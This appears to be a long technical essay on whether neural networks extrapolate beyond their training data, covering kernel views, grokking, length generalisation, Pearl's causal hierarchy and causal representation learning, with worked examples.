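Here Lᵢ′ is the slope of the loss at example i, and ∇y(x) lists how much each weight affects the prediction at x. The dot product is large if the weight changes that alter the prediction at xᵢ also alter it at x. Summing these dot products over training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel. The final prediction is the untrained network's output plus a sum over training examples, weighted by this kernel.

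Domingos concludes that deep learning resembles a method that "simply memorizes the data", which would explain why networks become unreliable as inputs move away from the training examples. One technical reservation, which Domingos points out, is that the coefficients aᵢ depend on x, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. Another is that real training takes steps of finite size. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extend the theorem to finite steps, with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. They also find the x-dependent coefficients hard to interpret.

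More seriously, the form of the equation doesn't imply locality. For a straight-line model y = wx, the kernel is K(x, x′) = x·x′, and the sum becomes (Σ aᵢxᵢ)x, another straight line. If the true relation is linear, this kernel machine can learn it from data between −1 and 1 and be exactly right at 1,000. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), similarity approaches zero far from the data, so the prediction approaches b. How far a kernel machine can extrapolate depends on its kernel, and in a deep network the path kernel depends on weights learned from the data. Domingos concedes that inputs far apart can still be similar under the network's kernel, and gives the peaks of a sine wave as an example.

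*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a learned kernel can change. The experiment used a kernel machine, with no neural network or gradient descent. The task was addition modulo 61, which keeps only the remainder after division by 61. Each number was entered as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. In each round, the program fitted the training sums exactly, measured which directions in the input most affected its predictions, and rescaled the input to emphasise them. Its accuracy on new sums stayed close to zero for the first eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%.

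A fixed measure of similarity is misleading for this task, because the training sums that most resemble 17 + 30 are those that also contain 17 or 30, and every one of them has a different answer. Once the program had learned a suitable measure, it got every new sum right, though it still worked by comparing new sums with stored ones, as a kernel machine does. Calling a network "only a kernel machine" is therefore a weak objection to the claim that it has learned a rule.

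Domingos's account fits better where training does not produce a suitable kernel. Courtois and colleagues found that networks solved simple tasks perfectly, but a network they trained to recover a shape from its boundary failed on shapes too different from those in its training data.

### Straight lines outside the data

Each unit in a ReLU network, a common kind of neural network, turns its weighted sum z into max(0, z), whose graph is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. The function the whole network computes is therefore made of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, far from the training data, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin, assuming an extremely wide network and extremely small training steps. They also found that in ordinary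 trained networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that continues along the tangent predicts

y = 1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1

Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1 and continues along the tangent at x = 1 beyond them. It predicts 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. A real network's slope at the edge will differ a little from 2, but more examples between −1 and 1 would only bring it closer to the tangent. The data determine the function only inside that interval, so predictions outside it depend on the network's inductive bias.

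Changing the activation function changes that bias. If each unit squares its weighted sum, a two-layer network can express only quadratic functions, so a network that matches x² between −1 and 1 matches it everywhere and predicts 9 at x = 3. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks of this kind extrapolated quadratic functions but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers introduce higher powers of x.

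The same idea explains some successes on harder problems. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the road from that neighbour, then taking the smallest total. If a network passes messages between neighbouring towns and has the minimum built in, its trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks handled maps with unfamiliar sizes, structures and road lengths better than networks that sum the messages.

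They also trained networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. A network that received masses, positions and velocities didn't extrapolate well to new masses and distances. It did better when it also received, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the separation vector and divided by the cube of the distance. That quantity is Newton's law of gravitation apart from a constant, so the researchers had supplied the theory and the network only had to add up the forces. This is good evidence that networks aren't inherently confined to their training region, but it isn't evidence that they can find such theories themselves.

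A ReLU network needs varied training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that it will learn such a function correctly everywhere if its training examples cover all directions from the origin. If every camel in a photograph collection stands in a desert, the collection lacks some combinations of features, such as a camel on grass, and the proof does not establish what the network will do with them.

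### Addition on a circle

A network trained on addition modulo a prime can learn the right operation without a designer building it in. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. As in the kernel experiment, each number was an arbitrary symbol. They then worked out from the network's weights and activations how it computes the answer.

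The method is easiest to follow with a modulus of 5. The network assigns each number n a point on a circle at the angle 72° × n, storing it as a cosine and a sine. To add 3 and 4:

1. It looks up 3 at 216°, which is (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 at 288°, which is (0.31, −0.95).
2. It combines them with the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. The result is (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°. The full turn in 216° + 288° = 504° has dropped out.
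3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(144° − 72° × c). For c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, making them hard to tell apart. The network instead uses five circles, on which each step from n to n + 1 covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360°/113. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5 if the circles are weighted equally. With the same weights, an answer that is off by one gets different scores on the five circles, and they add up to about −2.

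Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made predictions worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so these were mostly noise.

The network first memorised the training sums and did badly on new ones for thousands of passes through the data. Its test accuracy then climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The change inside the network was more gradual. From about pass 1,400, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to performance on the training sums, which means that the network was relying more on the circles and less on memory. The final jump in test accuracy came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar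 constraint never made this transition.

So the network learned a rule, and the rule takes the form of a manifold. Critics who describe representations as maps have in mind objects like this circle in a 128-dimensional space. The circle is useful because its points add the way the numbers do, so a representation can be a manifold and also have structure. Closeness on these circles does not depend on which numbers occur together, since the training pairs were a random sample. On the circle with frequency 35, consecutive numbers are about 112° apart.

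Whether this counts as extrapolation again depends on the definition. Each number is a separate symbol, so every test pair lies outside the convex hull of the training pairs. But every number appeared in training, and the network has no symbol for 113 or anything beyond it, so it generalised to new combinations of numbers and not to a new range. It also needed to train on 30% of all possible cases, which is a lot of data for such a simple rule. Dense sampling alone can't explain its success, though, because the neighbouring sums all have different answers, and copying one would give the wrong result.

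Training can find solutions other than the circle method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a transformer turns modular multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². To multiply 3 by 4, one adds the exponents to get 5, subtracts 4 because the powers repeat every four steps, and arrives at 2¹ = 2. Earlier analyses had found many frequencies because they arranged the numbers in ordinary order. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the same network shows a few clean circles. So when an analysis finds no structure in a network, the reason may be that it used the wrong coordinates.

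### Longer inputs

A child who can add 16-digit numbers can also add 100-digit ones, because the rule is the same in every column and needs only that column's two digits and the carry from the column to its right. School addition can therefore test a network outside the range it was trained on. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on inputs longer than any in training.

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs because they are too loosely constrained. Every position can attend to every other, and each layer can apply a different rule, so a transformer can learn patterns that hold only at the training length. In Wei's alternative, each position takes input only from its neighbours, and one learned rule applies at all positions and steps. The network rounds its values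 to discrete symbols, which stops small errors from accumulating, and repeats the rule until nothing changes, so a longer chain of carries takes more steps. After training on 16-digit sums, the network reportedly added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

This is a single-author preprint, but the result is plausible because, as with the squaring unit, the design builds in exactly what column addition requires. Wei also claims that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model "has not learned the rule at all". This is too strict, because a system can have the right rule and carry it out imprecisely, as people do with long sums. In the wind-tunnel experiments, the accuracy of the small transformer that tracked hidden states fell slightly on longer sequences but did not collapse in the way Wei describes.

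Whether an ordinary transformer can go beyond interpolation may depend on how simply it can express the solution. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) recounts a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalise to longer inputs if a short enough program for the task exists in RASP, a small programming language designed to mirror what transformers compute. If they are right, two tasks that look equally easy to a person could differ greatly in difficulty for a transformer. Theorists have proved length generalisation in particular settings; *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) does so for models that write out intermediate steps. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), training on a few long strings can help more than training on many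 short ones, much as examples in every direction helped the ReLU networks more than further examples in the same few directions.

Combining skills doesn't remove the limit on length. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* studies models made by merging the output scores of several models, and proves that under certain conditions the merged model can do the combined task. Merging doesn't fix a component that fails at a new length, such as an adder that fails at 17 digits, so the guarantee holds at that length only if every component already works there and the conditions still hold.

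## What observational data can and cannot reveal about causes

Examples of y = x² between −1 and 1 do not determine the function outside that interval. Data can leave causal questions open even within the region they cover, and collecting more of the same data does not help.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an everyday question for each:

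1. Association (seeing): What does a symptom tell us about the disease? The answer is an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x).
2. Intervention (doing): If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? The answer is P(y | do(x)).
3. Counterfactual (imagining): Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The answer depends on what would have happened to the same headache without the aspirin.

A complete structural causal model is enough to answer all three, but scientists usually have only data.

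### Two lamps

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time, and on 90% of days they are either both on or both off. Writing 1 for "on", a long record of the lamps gives these proportions:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose a fair coin toss sets X to 0 or 1 each day, and Y matches X nine times out of ten. If the coin set Y instead, and X matched Y nine times out of ten, the joint distribution of X and Y would be the same, so observing them could not distinguish the two cases. Intervening to set X to 1 could. If X causes Y, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. If Y causes X, the intervention removes X's dependence on Y, while the coin still sets Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

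A million more days of records would give more precise estimates of the four proportions but wouldn't answer the causal question. Training a network on the records doesn't help either, because both cases have the same ideal predictor and the same lowest achievable average loss, 1.47 bits per day (1 bit for the first lamp and 0.47 for the second, given the first).

A hidden timer might also influence both lamps. In that case P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. X is already on for half of all days, so switching it on changes nothing on those days. Both lamps are on for 45% of all days, and X alone is on for 5%. For the remaining half, the record does not show what Y would have done with X on. Knowing that X always lights up before Y would rule out Y as a cause of X, but it would not narrow this range.

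Experiments leave some counterfactual questions open in the same way. Suppose they establish that lamp X drives lamp Y, which is on 90% of the time when X is on and 10% of the time when X is off. A fault might reverse the signal on 10% of days. Alternatively, Y might copy X on 80% of days, stay stuck on for 10% and stay stuck off for 10%. Switching X on or off gives the same odds for Y under both accounts. But the accounts differ about what would have happened if X had been off on a day when both lamps were on. Under the reversing fault, Y would certainly have been off. Under the sticking fault, the probability that Y would still have been on is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine.

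### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a theorem about acyclic structural causal models with a finite number of variables, each with finitely many possible values. The models may include hidden common causes. For almost all such models, the complete facts about associations do not determine all the facts about interventions, and the complete facts about interventions do not determine all the counterfactuals. In the first case, some other model has the same associations as the true one but differs in the effects of some intervention. In the second, some other model has the same intervention effects but differs in some counterfactual.

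"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model with probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which Y always copies X, because experiments would also settle what Y would have been on any particular day.

Observations can still answer some causal questions. The lamp table alone, for example, rules out a value of 0.3 for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The theorem applies to a human statistician as much as to a neural network if both have the same data and no other knowledge, and extra computing time helps neither of them. "No other knowledge" is the theorem's most important condition, as a hypothetical medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows.

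In one example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug appears to help because doctors give it mostly to people who were likely to live anyway.

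Suppose an analyst also knows that, apart from chance, the doctors decide on blood pressure alone. She can then compare like with like. Among patients with high blood pressure, survival is 100% with the drug and 70% without it; among the others it is 1.6% and 31%. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so if everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

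She got the right answer without running an experiment, but her knowledge of how the doctors decide came from outside the table. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an adage for this, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise write in *Causal Inference* that the field requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

### Assumptions that settle the direction

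The assumptions can be much more general than a fact about doctors. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus a coin toss, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. Whatever the roll, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1. But the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. So if we assume that an effect is always a function of its cause plus noise independent of the cause, X must be the cause. Without that assumption, a more contrived mechanism could generate X from Y with the right probabilities.

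This trick fails in some common cases. If the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, models in either direction fit the data equally well. The same is true of the lamps, since either one could be copying the other with 10% errors.

A third variable can also help reveal causal direction. Suppose we toss coins A and B, and a bell C rings if either lands heads. The coins are uncorrelated, but once the bell has rung, tails on A means heads on B. If C caused both A and B, or lay on a causal path between them, A and B would normally be correlated, so this pattern suggests that C is their common effect. This inference assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are not independent merely because two causal effects cancel exactly.

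Other patterns stay ambiguous even if we assume faithfulness. In both the chain A → C → B and the fork A ← C → B, A and B are correlated overall but independent given C. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. Telling them apart requires an intervention or an assumption about the noise or the form of the mechanisms.

A network's inductive bias could in principle serve as such an assumption. But ordinary training for prediction does not reward a network for getting the causal direction right, so a claim that it has done so needs evidence beyond its predictive accuracy.

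### Text is not a record of lamps

Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) applies the same reasoning to current AI, arguing that a system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", meaning association. He counts virtually all large language models among these systems.

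The weak step is the assumption that text is observational data. People write down what happened when they did things. Imagine adding a column I to the record of the lamps, which shows whether an experimenter left X alone, switched it on or switched it off, choosing at random each day. Then

P(Y = 1 | I = "switched on") = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

The left side is an ordinary conditional probability, which a network can learn by prediction. A language model can learn how sentences beginning "I switched X on, and Y..." tend to end. This is an association between words, but it contains the answer to a question about intervention. The theorem still holds, because it applies to the columns of a particular table, and this table has a column that the first one lacked.

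*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about scientific papers: reading about an experiment instead of running it does not turn its results into observational data. Whether data are observational depends on how the values came about, not on whether the learner received them passively.

However, much of what people write about their actions is no better evidence about causes than the raw survival figures for the drug. A doctor may report that she gave the drug and the patient recovered, without mentioning that she chose the patient for his high blood pressure. A model that learns from many such reports will learn the misleading 74%. Lampinen and colleagues discuss earlier work on this problem by Ortega and colleagues, who found that an agent cannot in general learn to act well by imitating an expert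 if hidden variables affect what the expert does.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a passive learner can learn from records of an expert's actions. They generated small causal systems with five variables, A to E, and drew new causal links, strengths and noise levels for every episode. In each episode, an expert program first set each variable in turn and measured what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A transformer-based agent learned to imitate the expert without acting itself during training.

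In all the training systems, D had no effect on E, not even through other variables. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to run its own experiments. It achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy significantly better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever earlier action had given the highest value, or going by correlations. When the agent could only observe the test systems, it could no longer do the task.

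The agent could have copied the experiments, since the expert always tested the variables in a fixed order. The final action is harder to explain as copying, because the right choice depended on a link that had never occurred in training. In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

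This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the training records contained the results of interventions. From those records, the agent passively learned a method for investigating new systems, which it then applied by intervening on each one.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each written puzzle, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model had to choose experiments to find out which. It was given four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, then a puzzle where the answer was the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

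Explanations mattered even more when the data were ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in a visual version of the puzzle in which the rewarded object was always unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature determined them. Explanations supplied this missing causal information, so agents that also had to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

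People seem to gain less from watching. In earlier studies, adults often failed to work out rules under which an effect needs two causes together when someone else presented the evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who could choose their own tests did well on such rules, but those who proposed tests and then saw the outcomes of someone else's did as badly as passive learners. This is compatible with the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose agents chose their own tests once training was over. Lampinen and colleagues also do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and their systems were small and free of feedback loops.

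### Causal parrots

Critics accept most of this but reply that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", as Willig and colleagues put it in a passage quoted by Lampinen and colleagues. Zečević and colleagues gave the idea its name in *Causal Parrots* (2023). According to the summary in Roy and Parbhoo's *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), they argue that the text already contains causal facts and that models learn correlations among the statements of those facts, so their answers look causal although no causal inference has taken place. For example, a model can learn that altitude lowers temperature from a thousand web pages without inferring the relationship itself.

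The parrot argument is a different complaint from Fokoué's. If the text contains causal facts and the model can repeat them, the model has access to more than associations between the things the text describes. The parrot argument is about what happens when the text doesn't contain the needed fact, and that can be tested.

A good test uses a causal system that nobody has written about. *CausaLab* (Zhang, 2026) describes an imaginary laboratory whose hidden laws a program draws at random. An AI agent receives some measurements, intervenes on one crystal, and has to predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same laws. The test also checks whether the agent has recovered the right mechanism, because a lucky guess could produce the right number. Another check is to rename the variables. Roy and Parbhoo report that the scores of fine-tuned models that had done well on one causal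 benchmark collapsed when the variables were renamed, which suggests the models had relied on wording. A third check is to keep the wording and change the result of the experiment, since a model that reasons from the evidence should then change its answer.

By this standard, Lampinen and colleagues' small agents did more than repeat causal facts, since each test system was new and the crucial link was missing from training. The evidence from Chinchilla is weaker because the model chose among only three features and needed examples with the reasoning spelled out. On *CausalGame*, a harder benchmark with hidden confounders, biased samples and noisy measurements, 29 frontier language-model agents consistently failed.

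### What an intervention adds

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) quantifies the difference between learners that can intervene and learners that can't, using a set of environments that look identical in observational data but reward different actions. Regret is the reward a learner misses by not acting optimally. Every learner limited to the observational data has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4, while one well-chosen intervention can reduce it to zero. As a simple illustration of how such a number can arise, if one of two buttons gives half a point more than the other and the data cannot show which, the best policy in the worst case is to toss a coin, which loses a quarter of a point on average. The gap comes from the information each learner receives, so giving the observational learner a better architecture wouldn't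 close it.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar lower limit. If two causal models fit the observations but predict different results for some fraction of the possible interventions, any learner that uses only observational data will, in the worst case, be wrong on at least half that fraction. The paper's method starts with all the candidate models that fit the data, performs an intervention for which their predictions differ, discards the models that predicted wrongly, and repeats. It stops when the remaining models agree on every intervention up to a chosen cost. Several models may remain, but if the true one was among the original candidates, they all predict the results of those interventions correctly.

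The researchers tried the method on image classifiers trained on pictures in which the colour of the ink matched the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did. An average of 13.6 edits per picture was enough to certify how a classifier would respond to the remaining edits. But the guarantee depends on the list of candidates. When a classifier bypassed an internal step that every candidate included, the method could issue a false certificate without warning. Running 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of those false certificates.

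Roy and Parbhoo make a stronger claim, that fine-tuning and prompting cannot teach a language model to tell similar causal hypotheses apart. They treat the model as a kernel machine whose weights have a total size of at most B. If the similarity of two texts is at least 1 − δ, on a scale where identical texts score 1, the model's scores for them can differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ)

where κ is a constant. Two rival hypotheses about d variables may differ by a few words in a description whose length grows with d². So δ shrinks like 1/d², and doubling the number of variables halves the largest possible difference in score.

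The inequality is correct, but it applies only if training leaves the model's measure of similarity almost unchanged. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine learned modular addition by changing that measure, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether a language model could escape the inequality in the same way. The inequality also seems to imply too much, because a predictor of this kind would struggle to detect a single "not" in a long contract, and language models often do detect it.

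This limit also differs from the one in the causal hierarchy theorem. The task in the benchmark that Roy and Parbhoo use is to decide whether a causal claim is true in every graph consistent with a list of correlations. This is a logic problem, and the correlations are enough to solve it. Their main illustration, however, is a chain and a fork, which are Markov equivalent, so no method can distinguish them from correlations alone. Under their own definition, the rival hypotheses should not be equivalent.

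As a remedy, they propose asking an unmodified language model a series of small questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. They call these questions interventions, but nobody changes a real system, so the answers add no information beyond what was already in the model and the problem text. The procedure greatly raised scores on the original benchmark, probably because it breaks a long deduction into short steps. Their larger benchmark is less informative because the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten every method they tried.

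## When causal variables can be recovered from raw data

In the causal puzzles so far, the variables describing lamps, coins and drugs came as columns in a table because somebody had already chosen them. A photograph consists of thousands of pixel values, with no column for "position of the ball", and single pixels make poor causal variables. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Two positions change, one because of the other, but many pixels change with them, and a change in the lighting could alter every pixel in the picture.

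Causal representation learning tries to find the variables as well as the arrows between them. It assumes that

x = g(z)

where z = (z₁, …, zₙ) is a list of causal variables that obey a structural causal model, and the mixing g turns them into pixels or words. The learner sees x and knows neither z nor g. The variables are identifiable if every solution that fits the data, under the stated assumptions, agrees on them up to harmless relabelling. Two kinds of relabelling always remain: the order of the variables is arbitrary, and so is the scale of each, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove that even data from interventions cannot remove these two.

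### Rotated factors

Suppose a picture shows a ball whose position z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now define

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45° and preserves distances, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second mixing g′, which rotates back and then applies g, produces the same pictures from w with the same probabilities. No number of pictures can show whether z or w is the right description. The choice matters for interventions, because moving the ball without changing its brightness changes both w₁ and w₂.

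Gaussian factors are a special case only when the mixing is linear. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating them visibly tilts it. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to undo linear mixing when the factors are independent and not Gaussian. If the mixing function g can be any smooth function, though, the ambiguity comes back even for non-Gaussian factors. For example, we can convert each evenly spread factor to a Gaussian score by rank, rotate the scores by 45° and convert them back. This moves the point (0.84, 0.5) to (0.76, 0.76) and (0.16, 0.5) to (0.24, 0.24). The new factors are again independent and evenly spread, but changing one old factor changes both new ones.

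Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many transformations keep the distribution the same while making every new factor depend on every old one. A representation is "disentangled" if each of its entries follows a single factor. A method given only images cannot distinguish the old factors from the new ones, so it must fail to disentangle at least one of the two sets. The theorem rules out success on arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues add that real data may have a structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit.

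Causal links between the variables make them even harder to recover. In the barometer model, the air pressure, the reading and the storm are all functions of three independent noise terms. A learner could use the noise terms as its variables, with no causal links between them, and treat the physics as part of the mixing function that turns variables into images. It would reproduce every picture of the weather station without representing how air pressure affects the reading and the storm.

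Experiments by Locatello and colleagues fit the theorem. The researchers trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a few noisy numbers and then reconstruct it. They used six methods and seven collections of pictures with known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (how heavily training enforces the method's extra constraint) together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they applied the settings that scored best on one collection to another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials.

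### Time, pairs and environments

Extra information can break the symmetry between z and w. Suppose the pictures are frames of a video in which the ball drifts slowly while its brightness flickers, so that position has a correlation of 0.9 with its value one frame earlier and brightness a correlation of 0.1. Position and brightness carry no information about each other across frames, but w₁ in one frame has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with w₂ in the frame before. A learner looking for entries that don't predict each other over time will select z. If position and brightness had the same correlation from one frame to the next, the two terms would cancel and the video wouldn't help distinguish z from w. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of time series with non-linear mixing to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016 and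 2017.

Paired views, unlike separate datasets, show the same scene before and after a change. If the ball moves by one unit, only one entry of z changes, while w₁ and w₂ both change by 0.71. A learner that favors representations in which few entries change will choose z, provided that other pairs change only the brightness. Such pairs are valuable because everything else in the scene, including the noise, stays fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore class them as counterfactual data, and point out that they are harder to obtain than separate datasets.

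Separate datasets, or environments, can also be enough. Suppose that in a second collection the ball's position varies more, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. Position and brightness are still independent, but w₁ and w₂ now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so only z has independent components in both environments. This argument requires g to be the same in both. If the camera changed too, a learner could attribute the difference between the datasets to the change in g. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that environments that may differ in arbitrary ways need not be useful.

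### Holding one variable still

These calculations all concern a rotation, and a real mixing can do much more than rotate. Ahuja and colleagues prove a theorem that deals with the bending and the rotating in turn. They assume that

- g is a polynomial of finite degree, and different z always give different x;
- the values of z fill a solid region, so no variable is a fixed function of the others;
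- in a second dataset, one unknown variable zᵢ has a constant value, while the others still fill a solid region.

The learner trains an encoder, which turns x into a representation ẑ, and a polynomial decoder of the same degree as g, which turns ẑ back into x. Together they must reconstruct both datasets perfectly, and one entry of ẑ, ẑₖ, must be constant throughout the second dataset. Under these conditions, ẑₖ = e·zᵢ + b for some numbers e and b, so ẑₖ recovers zᵢ up to scale and shift.

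Perfect reconstruction rules out nonlinear distortion of the learned variables. Take a single true variable z, its learned counterpart ẑ, and a polynomial mixing of degree two. The decoder computes combinations of 1, ẑ and ẑ², which must equal combinations of 1, z and z². So both ẑ and ẑ² are polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain a z⁴ term, which exceeds that degree. So ẑ is a linear function of z, plus a constant. With several variables, the same reasoning gives ẑ = Az + c for some invertible matrix A.

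A could still be a rotation, but the second dataset rules this out. The entry ẑₖ is a weighted sum of zᵢ and the other variables. In the second dataset ẑₖ and zᵢ are both constant, so the weighted sum of the others must be constant too. Since the others vary in every direction, their weights must all be zero. For example, if the researcher holds one ball at a fixed height while a second ball moves, an entry that mixed the two heights would change as the second ball moved.

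The proof doesn't use causation. Ahuja and colleagues note that selecting pictures with a certain background colour from an ordinary collection works as well as an experiment that fixes the colour. The theorem therefore shows that the variables can be recovered, but not which of them cause which others.

In simulations with polynomial mixing, the learned variables had average correlations of 0.95 to 1 with the true ones. In rendered images of two balls, where the mixing is not polynomial, one intervention per variable gave correlations of only 0.33 to 0.43. Fixing each variable at nine different values raised them to between 0.81 and 0.88. This is consistent with another theorem, which shows that enough interventions allow approximate recovery under general smooth mixings.

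Von Kügelgen and colleagues recover the arrows as well, without assuming a polynomial, but they need more from the data. For each variable there must be a pair of datasets in which two different interventions cut it off from its usual causes and draw its value at random. The learner knows which datasets form a pair, but not which variable the pair concerns. In either dataset, the density of a picture is a product of all the mechanisms and a factor that comes from g. Dividing one density by the other cancels everything except the two interventions:

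p(x) / p′(x) = q(zᵢ) / q′(zᵢ)

If q is a Gaussian with mean 1 and q′ a Gaussian with mean 0, both with variance 1, the logarithm of this ratio is zᵢ − ½. The learner can therefore recover the variable by measuring how much more common each picture is in one dataset than in the other. Once it has all the variables, it can find the causal arrows, because any variable that still depends on zᵢ after an intervention has randomised zᵢ must be an effect of zᵢ. The proof also assumes faithfulness, a smooth and invertible g shared by all the datasets, and a known number of variables. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, drop the assumptions of faithfulness and a known number of variables for a class of measurement models, and need at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable.

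### What the training data of large models offer

A web-scale collection of text, pictures and video plausibly has several of the features needed to recover causal variables. Video has temporal structure. Consecutive frames, edited photographs and successive versions of a computer program are close to paired views. Newspapers from different countries and decades are different environments, often labeled with a date and place.

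The other assumptions look much less realistic. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues needs interventions that each change a single mechanism, but two countries differ in thousands of mechanisms at once. People's actions rarely cut a variable off from its usual causes, because people act for reasons, like the doctor who prescribes based on blood pressure. The mixing is not invertible either, since a wall hides what is behind it and most sentences about a storm omit the air pressure. Text also has no single mixing, since two reporters who watch the same event write different articles.

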